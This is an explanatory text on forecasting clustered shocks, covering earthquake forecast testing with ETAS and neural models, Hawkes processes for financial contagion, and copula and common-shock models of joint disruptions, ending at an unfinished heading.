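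An earthquake is occasionally followed by a larger one. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Kamchatka on 20 July 2025, and a magnitude 8.8 followed nine days later. For the week after the second earthquake, the USGS gave a 24 percent chance of another of magnitude 7 or more and a 2 percent chance of one of magnitude 8 or more.

### Testing forecasts before the earthquakes happen

Morán Pérez (2026), in *A quake with a 4.0 magnitude struck near Manhattan Beach*, reported another earthquake on 3 December, during the week for which the USGS had given a 33 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more. One outcome is almost no evidence about whether 33 percent was the right number. Testing that would require many such forecasts, about a third of which should come true if the probabilities are right.

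The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) organises tests of this kind. Its strictest tests are prospective. Forecasters submit their forecasts, or the programs that produce them, before the earthquakes happen, so they can't adjust a model to fit events they already know about. CSEP grew out of a Californian project that collected five-year forecasts in a common format (*High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*, 2009). In August 2009, CSEP started an experiment in Italy, which drew eighteen five-year and ten-year forecasts in its first round (*Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, 2010).

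CSEP's one-day forecasts for California used a common format, which left little room for argument about what a forecaster meant. *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012) describes the format, which divided the map into cells of 0.1 degrees and the magnitudes from 3.95 to 8.95 into steps of 0.1. ETAS was one of the two one-day models tested.

In the current version of the test, a model runs 10,000 simulations of the next 24 hours. The tester checks whether the actual number of earthquakes falls within the range that covers most of the simulations, and checks their locations, magnitudes and overall likelihood in the same way. A model whose probabilities were exactly right would pass each check on about 95 percent of days.

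Stockman and colleagues report that ETAS has done consistently well in CSEP's prospective experiments. Zhu adds that models based on the physics of stress seldom beat it in prospective tests, even though they use fault information that ETAS does not. One reason is that this information is often poor in the first days after an earthquake, when forecasts matter most.

Prospective tests are slow, so researchers also run pseudo-prospective ones, in which a model forecasts past earthquakes using only the data available at each date. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) reports a test of this kind, run in monthly steps from 2000 to 2023. ETAS produced better forecasts when its background rate varied from place to place than when the rate was the same everywhere.

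ETAS does worst on the days with the most earthquakes, which are also the most dangerous. When Stockman and colleagues ran the CSEP checks on past Californian earthquakes, ETAS passed the test of daily earthquake counts on 88 to 96 percent of days, depending on the catalogue. But it failed on the busiest days, and its forecasts were too low for about a week after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010. A forecaster can partly correct for this by allowing a wider spread of outcomes. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), ETAS with one extra parameter for the spread passed a test of extreme counts.

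### Neural networks against ETAS

Stockman and colleagues tested five neural networks on Californian earthquakes, and none did better overall than ETAS, even though ETAS has only about ten parameters and a fixed form. Some came close on timing, and the networks did best in quiet periods, when the background rate drifts but ETAS treats it as constant. They fell behind during large sequences. None of the five used magnitudes, and some used only the last 20 earthquakes, so a large earthquake soon dropped out of their input.

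Earlier claims for these networks rested on weak tests. Several of the networks were tested on a benchmark that excluded Japanese data from November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the largest earthquake in the country's recorded history. The benchmark also mixed training and test periods, so a network could learn about earthquakes from the aftershocks that followed them.

Newer models do better, partly by building on ETAS. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fed the ETAS rate and the recent history into a neural network. On an Italian sequence from 2016 and 2017, the combined model assigned a higher likelihood than ETAS to the timing of 55 to 58 percent of the earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. It improved most when its input included smaller earthquakes, which is consistent with evidence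 that they can account for a large share of triggering. It did not consistently predict magnitudes better than the Gutenberg-Richter law. The test was retrospective and ignored location.

Zhu instead trained a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators, to draw maps of future aftershocks. It beat the Reasenberg-Jones forecasts that the USGS uses, mainly because it learned to place aftershocks along faults, and it matched a well-tuned ETAS model on daily forecasts for southern California. So by 2026 neural networks had matched or slightly outperformed ETAS on some tasks, but had not yet done so in a long prospective test.

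### What carries over to wars and crises

The most useful lesson for other kinds of shock is to distinguish relative from absolute risk. In the three-shock example of the previous section, the first shock raised the rate from 0.15 to 1.15 a year, almost eightfold, but the chance of another shock in the following week was still only about 2 percent. Giving a government both figures could keep it from overreacting to the eightfold increase or ignoring a risk that builds up over months.

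After a new war breaks out, a forecaster could start from the average aftermath of similar wars and adjust the forecast as events come in, as the USGS does with aftershocks. A forecaster could also test a model pseudo-prospectively by fitting it to crises before 1950, forecasting the 1950s, then refitting it and repeating the process for later decades. Such a test would have to keep the extreme cases, because dropping the world wars as outliers would repeat the mistake of the Japanese benchmark.

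Parameter values estimated from earthquakes do not carry over to wars or financial crises, and there is far less data for estimating new ones. Stockman and colleagues used 79,037 earthquakes from the catalogue covering all of California for fitting and 23,059 for testing. No list of major wars or financial crises is nearly that long. Reinhart notes that researchers have fitted self-exciting models to terrorist attacks, so the models can be used for some human behaviour, but terrorist attacks are much more frequent than wars.

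The lack of a common scale may be an even bigger obstacle. The USGS could estimate the chance of a magnitude 5 from the expected number of magnitude 4s because the frequencies of both follow the same law. Wars are measured in deaths, banking crises in financial losses and helium shortages in missing cubic metres, and nobody knows how many small bank failures are equivalent to one border war. Without a common scale, a forecaster can't use the many small shocks to estimate the risk of the few large ones. Leaving out the small shocks also makes the estimated branching ratio too low, because any large shocks they triggered will look like background shocks.

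The mechanism that produces earthquakes has also barely changed over the decades of good records. The same kernel may not fit financial crises before and after deposit insurance, or wars before and after nuclear weapons. A longer record gives more events, but the older ones may reflect conditions that no longer exist.

Finally, people can react to a forecast of a shortage or crisis in ways that change the outcome, while earthquake forecasts do not affect earthquakes. If chipmakers hear that a helium shortage is likely, they may build up stocks, which could soften the shortage or, if they all buy at once, bring it forward. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Governments may step in to stop a cascade, but ETAS cannot represent this because in it an earthquake can only raise the rate of others. Intervention also makes forecasts harder to test. If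 a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of a banking crisis and the central bank then prevents one, the year is still recorded as one without a crisis.

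## Several kinds of shock: mutual excitation and financial contagion

In the ETAS model, earthquakes trigger only more earthquakes. A war can trigger a banking crisis or cut off a raw material, and the banking crisis may then ruin other suppliers. Hawkes allowed for this in 1971 with *mutually exciting* processes, in which a shock of one kind raises the rates of other kinds. Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy (2015), in *Hawkes processes in finance*, set out the general model. Each kind of shock has its own background rate, and the rate of kind i at time t is

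λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ φ_ij(t − t_m)

The sum runs over earlier shocks of every kind, where t_m is the date of shock m and j is its kind. The kernel φ_ij describes how a shock of kind j affects the rate of shocks of kind i. Three kinds of shock need nine kernels, because each kind can affect itself and the other two.

The area under φ_ij is the average number of shocks of kind i that one shock of kind j triggers directly. These averages form the *excitation matrix*, G, which replaces the branching ratio n. With only one kind of shock, G equals n.

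### An example with wars, financial crises and supply failures

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of shock | Background rate per year | Triggered by one war | Triggered by one financial crisis | Triggered by one supply failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Financial crisis | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Supply failure | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last three columns are the excitation matrix. The long-run rate of each kind is its background rate plus whatever other shocks trigger. No shock triggers wars here, so their long-run rate stays at 0.05 a year. If F and S are the long-run rates of financial crises and supply failures, then

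F = 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2F + 0.1S

S = 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2F

The solution is F = 0.10 and S = 0.15. Together the three kinds average 0.30 shocks a year, as in the earlier examples. The background rates add up to 0.20, so a third of all shocks are triggered.

For any number of kinds, let r be the list of long-run rates and μ the list of background rates. Then r = μ + Gr, and therefore

r = (I − G)^(−1) μ

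where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. With one kind of shock this is the earlier formula μ/(1 − n).

The inverse adds up the generations of the family tree. After one war, the expected numbers are:

| Generation | Financial crises | Supply failures |
|---|---|---|
| First (triggered directly by the war) | 0.300 | 0.600 |
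| Second | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Third | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Fourth | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| All later | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.46 | 0.69 |

One war therefore leads to an average of 0.46 financial crises and 0.69 supply failures. About a third of those financial crises come indirectly, for example when the war causes a supply failure that then ruins a bank's borrowers. One supply failure leads to an average of 0.13 financial crises.

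After the first few generations, each one is about 0.27 times the size of the one before. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of G, called its spectral radius. The process is stable if the spectral radius is below 1, because every cluster then dies out and the long-run rates are finite.

Each war directly triggers 0.9 other shocks on average, but the largest eigenvalue is only 0.27 because no shock triggers a war. A cluster can therefore contain at most one war, and the process would stay stable even if each war triggered five supply failures. If instead each supply failure triggered 0.3 wars on average, perhaps because states fought over scarce materials, the largest eigenvalue would rise to 0.52. The rate of wars would more than double to 0.11 a year, and the rate of all shocks would rise from 0.30 to 0.42 a year. Setting an entry in the matrix to zero is thus a strong assumption, especially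 where a positive entry would create a loop of shocks triggering each other.

Bacry and colleagues also give formulas for tracing shocks to their origins. In the original example, wars directly trigger 15 percent of financial crises, but 23 percent belong to clusters that began with a war. Preventing one war prevents 2.15 shocks on average, including the war itself, compared with 1.54 for a financial crisis and 1.15 for a supply failure.

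The same matrix gives the chance of a compound disruption. A war directly triggers at least one financial crisis with probability 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent, and at least one supply failure with probability 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 percent. It therefore directly triggers both with probability 0.26 × 0.45, or 11.7 percent. Including indirect triggering raises the probability to 19 percent.

These figures have no time limit. If the delays follow the exponential kernel used earlier, with an average of six months, a war has a 9 percent chance of directly triggering both a financial crisis and a supply failure within a year. If the three kinds of shock were independent, with the same long-run rates, the chance of both in a given year would be 1.3 percent, whether or not a war had just begun. Assuming independence would therefore understate the probability in the year after a war by a factor of about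 seven, even before counting background shocks and indirect triggering.

### A model of jumps in stock markets

Nobody has enough data on wars to estimate such a matrix precisely, but stock markets provide much more data. *Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes* (Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven, 2010) uses daily prices to study whether a sharp fall in one country's stock market makes further falls more likely there and in other countries.

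Sharp market moves come in groups. The US market moved by more than 5 percent on eight days between mid-September and mid-November 2008, and on only sixteen other days since the Second World War. Falls also spread from country to country. According to Aït-Sahalia in *Contagion and Optimal Portfolio Choice When Asset Returns are Self-Exciting*, a large decline in China in February 2007 was followed by falls in Europe and the United States, then in other Pacific markets and finally in China again. Weak US data on durable goods came out at about the same time, but the falls were far larger than the usual reaction to such news.

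The model splits the change in a market's price into three parts:

dX_i = m_i dt + σ_i dW_i + Z_i dN_i

X_i is the logarithm of the price in market i, and dX_i is its change over a very short time dt. The first term is a steady trend. The second is ordinary fluctuation, where W_i is a continuous random path (Brownian motion) and σ_i is the size of the fluctuation. The third is the jumps, where N_i is the number of jumps so far and Z_i is the size of each jump.

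Aït-Sahalia and colleagues replaced the Poisson jumps used in earlier models of this type with a mutually exciting Hawkes process that has an exponential kernel. A jump in market j raises the rate of jumps in market i by an amount b_ij, and the increase fades at rate β. One jump in market j therefore directly triggers b_ij/β jumps in market i on average, which is the entry G_ij of the excitation matrix.

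### How they estimated it

The data were daily stock indices from MSCI, up to the end of 2008. The series for the United States, the United Kingdom, developed Europe and Japan began in 1980, and those for Latin America and emerging Asia began in 1988.

Jumps are harder to date than earthquakes. A 3 percent fall could be a jump or ordinary daily variation, so Aït-Sahalia and colleagues had no list of events to put into the likelihood formula. They used the generalised method of moments instead. They derived formulas for averages that the model predicts, such as the variance of daily returns, and chose the parameter values that brought these predictions closest to the data.

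Different averages help estimate different parameters. Extreme returns help estimate the size and frequency of jumps. Correlations between one day's return and the next help estimate excitation, because in the model neither ordinary fluctuations nor Poisson jumps produce such correlations. The researchers fitted two markets at a time, with 13 parameters and 21 averages, and included correlations over lags of up to three days. They had to assume that both markets in a pair had the same background rate and the same rate of decay, because the estimates were otherwise too unstable.

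They also tested the method on 5,000 simulated histories with known parameters and recovered those parameters reasonably well. When they fitted the model to simulated Poisson jumps, which don't excite one another, the estimated excitation was close to zero.

For the correlations between days, Aït-Sahalia and colleagues kept only large falls, of more than 2 percent in most markets. A few months of unusually large ordinary fluctuations would also produce several such days close together, and the method could count them as jumps that trigger each other. The researchers argue that changing volatility alone cannot produce clusters as extreme as the real ones. That is a good reason to include jumps, but some of the estimated excitation may still come from changing volatility.

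### What they found

Dividing their estimates by the rate of decay gives an excitation matrix for each pair of markets:

| Market paired with the US | Decay rate per year | US to US | US to other | Other to US | Other to other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20.3 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Developed Europe | 21.8 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Japan | 21.3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
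| Latin America | 24.2 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Emerging Asia | 23.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

In the US–UK pair, a US jump raised the rate of US jumps by 17.1 a year and the rate of UK jumps by 13.1 a year. A UK jump raised the US rate by only 1.2 a year. These direct effects halve in about 12 days. The chance of a UK jump within ten trading days is under 2 percent if neither market has jumped recently, and about 31 percent just after a US jump, counting only direct triggering.

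Self-excitation in the US market was statistically significant in all five pairs. Transmission from the United States was significant for the United Kingdom, developed Europe and emerging Asia, but not for Japan or Latin America. Transmission to the United States was not significant in any pair.

The UK's estimated effect on the United States, 1.2 with a standard error of 2.9, is not statistically significant, but it still matters to the model's results. The largest eigenvalue of the US–UK matrix is about 0.91, close to the limit of 1, so small changes in the matrix have large effects. If the UK's effect were zero, the model's long-run rate of US jumps would fall from 4.6 to about 2.5 a year. If it were 3.2, the model would be unstable, and the data cannot rule out either value.

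The speed of decay is also uncertain. In the data, most of the correlation between days disappeared within five days. But in the fitted US–UK model, the total effect of a jump, including indirect triggering, eventually takes more than four months to halve. Averages over three days of lags are therefore a poor guide to the effect after three months.

### Does contagion really start in the United States?

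Time zones make it hard to tell whether the US market leads the others. When news breaks on a New York afternoon, the London and Tokyo markets have closed and can react only the next day. The US market then appears to lead even if all the markets would have reacted at the same time had they been open.

Aït-Sahalia and colleagues adjusted the dates and averages to reduce this problem, and for Japan they also ran a separate check with opening and closing prices. When they started each day at the Tokyo opening, US returns were correlated with Japanese returns the next day, but there was almost no correlation in the other direction. When they started it at the New York opening, the correlation from Japan to the United States was larger. They chose the first definition and estimated that a US jump raised the rate of Japanese jumps by 10.8 a year, against 1.5 in the other direction. The 10.8 estimate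 was significant only at the 90 percent level.

They based this choice on newspaper reports. They listed the 63 days between 1980 and 2008 on which the US market fell by more than 3 percent, and grouped falls that were less than six weeks apart. This gave 23 groups, compared with about 49 if the same falls had been spread at random over the 29 years. They then read the press coverage to see where each fall began and whether it spread. Most began with US news and spread abroad, with exceptions such as the Asian crisis of October 1997 and the Russian crisis of August 1998.

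But every event on this list includes a large fall in the United States, so a crash in Japan or Brazil that left the US market untouched could not appear on it. The list supports the claim that US falls usually spread, but it can't show how often foreign falls fail to reach the United States. The estimates in the table, however, use all the data and point the same way in all five pairs, so some asymmetry seems likely, though its size is much less certain.

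*Asymmetric excitation and the US bias in Portfolio Choice* (Fan, Laeven and van den Goorbergh, 2015) uses the asymmetry to explain why investors hold more US shares than standard theory recommends. US crashes spread quickly to smaller markets, so those markets offer less protection than their average correlation with the US market implies.

Clustering also changes the risk of large losses over ten days, a period banks commonly use in risk calculations. With Poisson jumps, two jumps in the same market within ten days are very unlikely. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues found that giving the Poisson jumps in two markets a correlation of 0.5 raised the chance of joint losses only slightly, while mutual excitation raised it greatly.

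### From stock markets to government debt and AI agents

The fitted model also gives a running estimate of the current rate of jumps. The 2010 paper proposed this estimate as a measure of market stress, and it peaked in the summer of 2002 and the autumn of 2008. This was a weak test, because the model was fitted to data that included both episodes. The journal version, *Modeling financial contagion using mutually exciting jump processes* (2015), added an out-of-sample forecasting study and again found that the US market usually influences other markets more than they influence it.

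In 2014, Aït-Sahalia, Laeven and Pelizzon's *Mutual Excitation in Eurozone Sovereign CDS* applied the model to a second problem, the eurozone debt crisis, using daily prices of credit default swaps for seven countries from 2007 to 2012. These contracts insure a lender against a borrower's default, so their price rises when investors think that default has become more likely.

In the model, shocks in Greece affected other countries more than shocks in those countries affected Greece. When a shock raised the price of ten-year insurance on Greek debt by about 3 percent, the model predicted a rise of about 1 percent for Italy and Spain and half a percent for France and Germany. Shocks in Ireland had much less effect. Lowering the price of insurance on Greek debt would therefore have helped the rest of the eurozone more than lowering it on Irish debt.

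The researchers point out that these estimated effects may be too large, because most of the jumps came in the few months before Greece defaulted in March 2012. The prices also include a premium for bearing risk, so the default rates they imply are not straightforward forecasts.

When Aït-Sahalia, Laeven and Pelizzon used only the data up to the spring of 2009, at the start of the crisis, they found no evidence of mutual excitation because there had been too few jumps. A regulator who fitted the model then would have had no warning of how the crisis would spread, although the model became informative once the first shocks arrived.

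*Analysis of Contagion in China's Stock Market* (2025) uses a Hawkes process with several kinds of event to model China's stock market, including how rises and falls spread from one industry to another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models failures among AI agents that work in finance. One agent's failure can trigger failures in others, and the largest eigenvalue of the excitation matrix determines whether such a cascade dies out. The model separately covers common shocks, such as a new way of attacking agents through their instructions or a fault in shared software. These can hit several agents at once, which mutual excitation alone would miss because in a Hawkes process a triggered event always comes after the event that triggered it.

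The shape of the kernel is another open issue. Bacry and colleagues report that kernels for trades and small price changes fade roughly as a power law, which calls models with exponential kernels into question. These findings suggest that an exponential kernel could miss weak, long-lasting effects. However, they come from much finer data than daily returns, so they do not show that the estimates for stock market jumps are wrong.

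### From market jumps to crises

These estimates are hard to use in a model of wars, financial crises and supply failures, mainly because a market jump is a much smaller event than a crisis. Of the 63 large falls in the US market, 22 came between September and December 2008, and a historian would count all of them as part of one financial crisis. The estimate that a US jump directly triggers 0.84 more therefore mainly describes what happens within a crisis. It doesn't measure how often one crisis triggers another, which is what the 0.2 in the worked example stands for. Some groups of jumps aren't part of a crisis in the wider economy at all. Eight of the 63 falls came between October 1987 and January 1988, but the next US recession didn't begin until 1990.

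The delays also differ greatly. At the decay rate estimated for the United States and the United Kingdom, about one in 26,000 directly triggered jumps would arrive more than six months after the jump that triggered it. With the kernel used in the worked example, the share is 37 percent. Traders can react to a fall within minutes, and a fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them the same day. A bank may take a year or more to admit that its loans have gone bad. An analysis of daily returns with three days of lags could not distinguish strong triggering at that speed from none.

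Stock market data also help estimate only one of the nine entries in the worked example's matrix, the one from finance to finance. Judging by the press reports, three of the 23 groups of falls began with war or terrorism: one after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, one after the attacks of September 2001, and one in March 2003, when hopes of a quick war in Iraq faded. That is far too few to estimate how often wars set off financial crises, even if all three had become crises.

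A forecaster could at least borrow the idea that excitation may run mostly one way, and avoid assuming that finance and supply affect each other equally, but would have to estimate the parameters from the history of wars and crises. The worked example has 13 parameters: three background rates, nine matrix entries and one decay rate. At its long-run rates, a century would average five wars, ten financial crises and fifteen supply failures. Wars would directly trigger only one or two of those ten financial crises, and the forecaster would still have to work out which ones.

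## Copulas and common shocks: dependence without triggering

A forecaster who cannot tell which shocks triggered which can still estimate how often they occur together. Copulas describe this dependence by joining the shocks' separate probability distributions into a joint one, but they don't explain why the shocks coincide. In common-shock models, outside events cause them to coincide.

### Sklar's theorem

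Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, introduces copulas with dice. Someone throws a die twice, and a gambler sees one number and bets on the other. Seeing the first throw doesn't help the gambler predict the second. But if the gambler always sees the smaller number, a 6 means the other is also a 6, and a 5 means the other is a 5 or a 6. Relabelling the faces 11 to 16 changes the numbers but not the dependence between them, which a copula describes.

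It does this by replacing values with ranks. Let X be a country's helium supply in a year and Y its bank lending. The distribution function F₁(x) is the chance that X is at most x, so a supply level that only 5 percent of years fall below has the rank 0.05. F₂(y) does the same for lending. In 1959 Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution has the form

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

where F(x, y) is the chance that X is at most x and Y is at most y, and C is a copula. The theorem also works in reverse, since any copula combined with any two separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution. A forecaster can therefore study helium supply and bank lending separately and choose C afterwards.

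Ranks help compare wars and crises, which have no common scale. We can say that a helium shortage and a fall in lending were each in their worst 5 percent without converting cubic metres into dollars. But converting values to ranks can distort a record. Mikosch (2005), in *Copulas*, points out that a series with no correlation over time can become highly correlated once each value is converted with its own distribution function.

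If X and Y are independent, C(u, v) = uv. Under the strongest positive dependence, the rarer event never happens without the other, and C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v. Two disruptions that each have a 5 percent annual chance can coincide in 0 to 5 percent of years, depending on the copula.

### Why a correlation is not enough

When variables follow a joint normal distribution, their correlations fully determine how they depend on each other. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, argued that risk managers need to look beyond correlation because many risks do not follow that distribution. Haugh (2016), in *An Introduction to Copulas*, illustrates the problem by simulating 5,000 points from each of two models. In both, each variable on its own is normal and the correlation is about 0.7, but large joint moves are much more common in the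 second model, which uses a Gumbel copula.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how likely three disruptions are to occur together. Suppose that each has a 5 percent chance of occurring in a given year, and that each pair occurs together in 0.25 percent of years, as independence implies. All the pairwise correlations are then zero, but the chance of all three in one year could be anything from 0 to 0.25 percent. The maximum is 20 times the 0.0125 percent chance under full independence.

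The size of a correlation is also hard to interpret. If one disruption has a 5 percent chance and another 20 percent, the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.46, even if the first never happens without the second. A correlation of 0.46 may therefore look moderate when it is the strongest possible for those probabilities.

### Two disruptions in one year

An invented example shows the effect of the copula. One disruption is a year in which helium supply falls into its worst 5 percent, and the other is a year in which bank lending does. If the two are independent, both happen in 0.25 percent of years.

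The *Gaussian copula* takes its dependence from the normal distribution:

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rank into the matching value of a standard normal variable, so 0.05 becomes −1.645. Φ_ρ is the joint distribution function of two such variables with correlation ρ (rho). With ρ = 0.5, the chance that both fall below −1.645 is about 1.2 percent.

The *Clayton copula* has a simpler formula:

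C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

A higher θ (theta) means stronger dependence. For a fair comparison, both copulas should have the same rank correlation. One measure of rank correlation is Kendall's tau. For two years picked at random, tau is the chance that the year with more helium also had more lending, minus the chance that it did not. For the Gaussian copula, tau is (2/π) · arcsin(ρ), which is 1/3 at ρ = 0.5. For the Clayton copula, it is θ/(θ + 2), so θ = 1 gives the same value. With the Clayton copula at θ = 1, the chance of both disruptions is 1/(20 + 20 − 1), or about 2.6 percent. With a third disruption of the same kind, the chance of all three is 1/(20 + 20 + 20 − 2), or 1.7 percent.

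| Copula | Both of two | All three | Second, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.25% | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 24% |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 51% |

The two dependent models have the same rank correlation, but the Clayton copula makes the double disruption twice as likely as the other model does, and the triple disruption more than three times as likely. The triple disruption is 138 times as likely under the Clayton copula as under independence.

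A century of records would rarely be enough to show which copula is right. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of a century without a double disruption is 78 percent with the independence copula, 29 percent with the Gaussian and 7 percent with the Clayton.

The Clayton copula is also asymmetric, with its strong dependence among low values. This suits a model of supply and lending, where low values are bad. A forecaster who instead measured shortages and losses, where high values are bad, but kept the same formula would put the probability of the double disruption at 0.48 percent rather than 2.6 percent.

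### Tail dependence

*Tail dependence* is the chance that one variable is extreme given that another is, in the limit as the threshold for "extreme" gets stricter. For low values, it is the limit of C(q, q)/q as q approaches zero. With the Clayton copula at θ = 1, C(q, q) = q/(2 − q). Dividing by q gives 1/(2 − q), which approaches 0.5.

Haugh notes that the limit is zero for the Gaussian copula unless the correlation is exactly 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the first normal variable is at −x, far below its average of zero. The second variable then averages −x/2, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it has to fall 0.58x standard deviations below that average to reach −x. The chance of this is 17 percent for a 1-in-20 disruption (x = 1.645) and 1.6 percent for a 1-in-10,000 disruption (x = 3.72), and it keeps shrinking as x grows.

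The next table gives the slightly higher chance of the second disruption when the first is at least as bad as the threshold.

| Chance of each disruption in a year | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | Clayton, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 51% |
| 1% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 50% |

Under the Gaussian copula, a sufficiently severe disaster in one area almost always happens without an equally severe one in another. That is a strong assumption about wars and financial crises, and anyone who uses the copula makes it, intentionally or not.

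### The Gaussian copula and the crisis of 2008

The best-known use of copulas is pricing credit. In the late 1990s, banks were selling contracts whose payments depended on several borrowers, such as insurance against the first default in a group. In *On Default Correlation*, Li (2000) proposed using copulas to price them.

Li objected to measuring the correlation between defaults within a single year, as earlier work had done, because the result depends on the period chosen. For a couple who are both 50, the two deaths are almost uncorrelated over one year, but within 100 years both are practically certain. He therefore modelled the time until each borrower defaults. He estimated the chance of default by each date from the prices of the borrower's bonds and an assumed recovery rate, then used a copula to combine the borrowers' separate distributions into a joint one. Li wrote that there is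 no unique way to do this, and chose copulas because they are simple and convenient. He also showed that CreditMetrics, an existing method, was equivalent to using a Gaussian copula.

The lecture slides *Models for Default Correlation* help explain the appeal of copulas by listing the drawbacks of three alternatives. Letting the borrowers' default rates move together produces too little dependence. Joint default events are difficult to fit and give unrealistic timing. "Infectious" defaults make intuitive sense but are hard to fit and to calculate with.

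According to Haugh, the Gaussian copula became the standard model for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells the pool in slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the senior slice loses money only after the others are used up. In the simplest version of the model, borrower i defaults if

X_i = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i

falls below a threshold. M is a standard normal variable that all borrowers share, like the state of the economy, and Z_i is another that belongs to borrower i alone. Once M is known, the defaults are independent. The Gaussian copula can thus represent the dangerous years described earlier. In the example with two disruptions, each has a 1 percent chance in an average year, when M is 0, and a 37 percent chance in a very bad year, when M is −2.

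Haugh's simplest CDO has 125 bonds, and the senior slice starts losing money at the seventh default. If each bond has a 1 percent chance of default, the chance of at least seven defaults is about 0.03 percent when defaults are independent and 4.4 percent when ρ = 0.3. The expected number of defaults is 1.25 in both cases.

Market prices did not fit the model well. Haugh explains that traders look for the ρ that reproduces each slice's market price. A correct model would give the same ρ for every slice, but in practice the values differ, and middle slices may have two solutions or none. Traders worked around this by using different correlations for different parts of the same CDO.

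When US house prices fell in 2007 and 2008, mortgage defaults rose together across the country and many highly rated CDO slices lost much of their value. Critics blamed the copula, and a model with one fixed correlation and no tail dependence is a poor guide to a nationwide collapse. According to WordDisk's *David X Li*, by 2005 Li was saying that very few people understood the essence of the model, and he had written that it had little justification in financial economics. The same page quotes an analyst, Kai Gilkes, who said that Li could not be blamed and that bankers had misused the model.

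The inputs were also at fault, and in the simple CDO they can matter more than the correlation. Doubling ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the chance of at least seven defaults only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, though the losses are larger when they come. If ρ stays at 0.3 and each bond's chance of default rises from 1 to 5 percent, the chance of at least seven defaults rises to about 30 percent. Li's method takes the default chances from market prices, so if investors underestimate defaults, as they did before 2007, its estimates will be too low as well, and a better copula would not correct them. Forecasters of wars and supply failures have the same problem, because the chance of each disruption on its own is uncertain.

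### Common-shock models

In 1967 Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin proposed a model in which the dependence has a physical cause. Two machines each face fatal shocks of their own, at rates λ₁ and λ₂, and a third kind of shock destroys both at once, at rate λ₁₂. All three kinds arrive as independent Poisson processes. The chance that the first machine survives beyond time s and the second beyond time t is

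P(T₁ > s, T₂ > t) = e^(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ · max(s, t))

because the common shock must not arrive before the later of the two times.

A disruption with a 5 percent chance of happening in a year has a total rate of 0.051 per year. If common shocks, such as the closure of a strait, account for half of that rate for each of two disruptions, both happen in 2.6 percent of years, the same as with the Clayton copula. If common shocks account for a fifth, both happen in 1.2 percent of years, the same as with the Gaussian copula. Expressing dependence as a share makes it easier to discuss, because a specialist might have an opinion on what share of helium shortages would come with a credit squeeze because of a single outside event, while few people have one on whether θ should be 1.

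The chance that three disruptions all occur in the same year depends on which of them each common shock causes. If half of each disruption's rate comes from a single kind of shock that causes all three, that chance is 2.5 percent. If all the disruptions instead come from three kinds of common shock, each of which causes a different pair, the chance falls to 0.19 percent. Every pair coincides in 2.6 percent of years in both cases, so the two cases look the same in data on pairs.

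An outside event does not always cause every disruption it could. In *Common Poisson Shock Models* (2003), Filip Lindskog and Alexander McNeil let each common shock cause each kind of loss with some probability. Suppose a strait closes once in 20 years on average, and each closure causes a helium shortage with probability 0.9 and a banking crisis with probability 0.4. If these outcomes are independent once the strait has closed, a closure causes both about once in 56 years. Each kind of loss, taken alone, still arrives as a Poisson process. Different disruptions can therefore occur together in this model, but they do not cluster over time, and a year with three disruptions is no more likely than any other to be followed by a bad year.

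A *Lévy copula* extends the idea to shocks of different sizes. An ordinary copula joins probabilities over a fixed period, such as a year, while a Lévy copula joins rates. Let u be the number of shocks per year above some size in one industry, and v the number above some size in another. The Lévy version of the Clayton copula gives the rate of events that exceed both sizes at the same moment as

(u^(−θ) + v^(−θ))^(−1/θ)

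With θ = 1, if helium shortages of a certain size occur once in 100 years and banking crises of a certain size once in 50, a single event causes both once in 100 + 50 = 150 years. If both rates are 0.051, the joint rate is half that, as in the first Marshall-Olkin example. A Lévy copula works for forecasts of any length, since the rates do not depend on whether the forecaster counts by month or decade.

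### Yes-or-no events and counts

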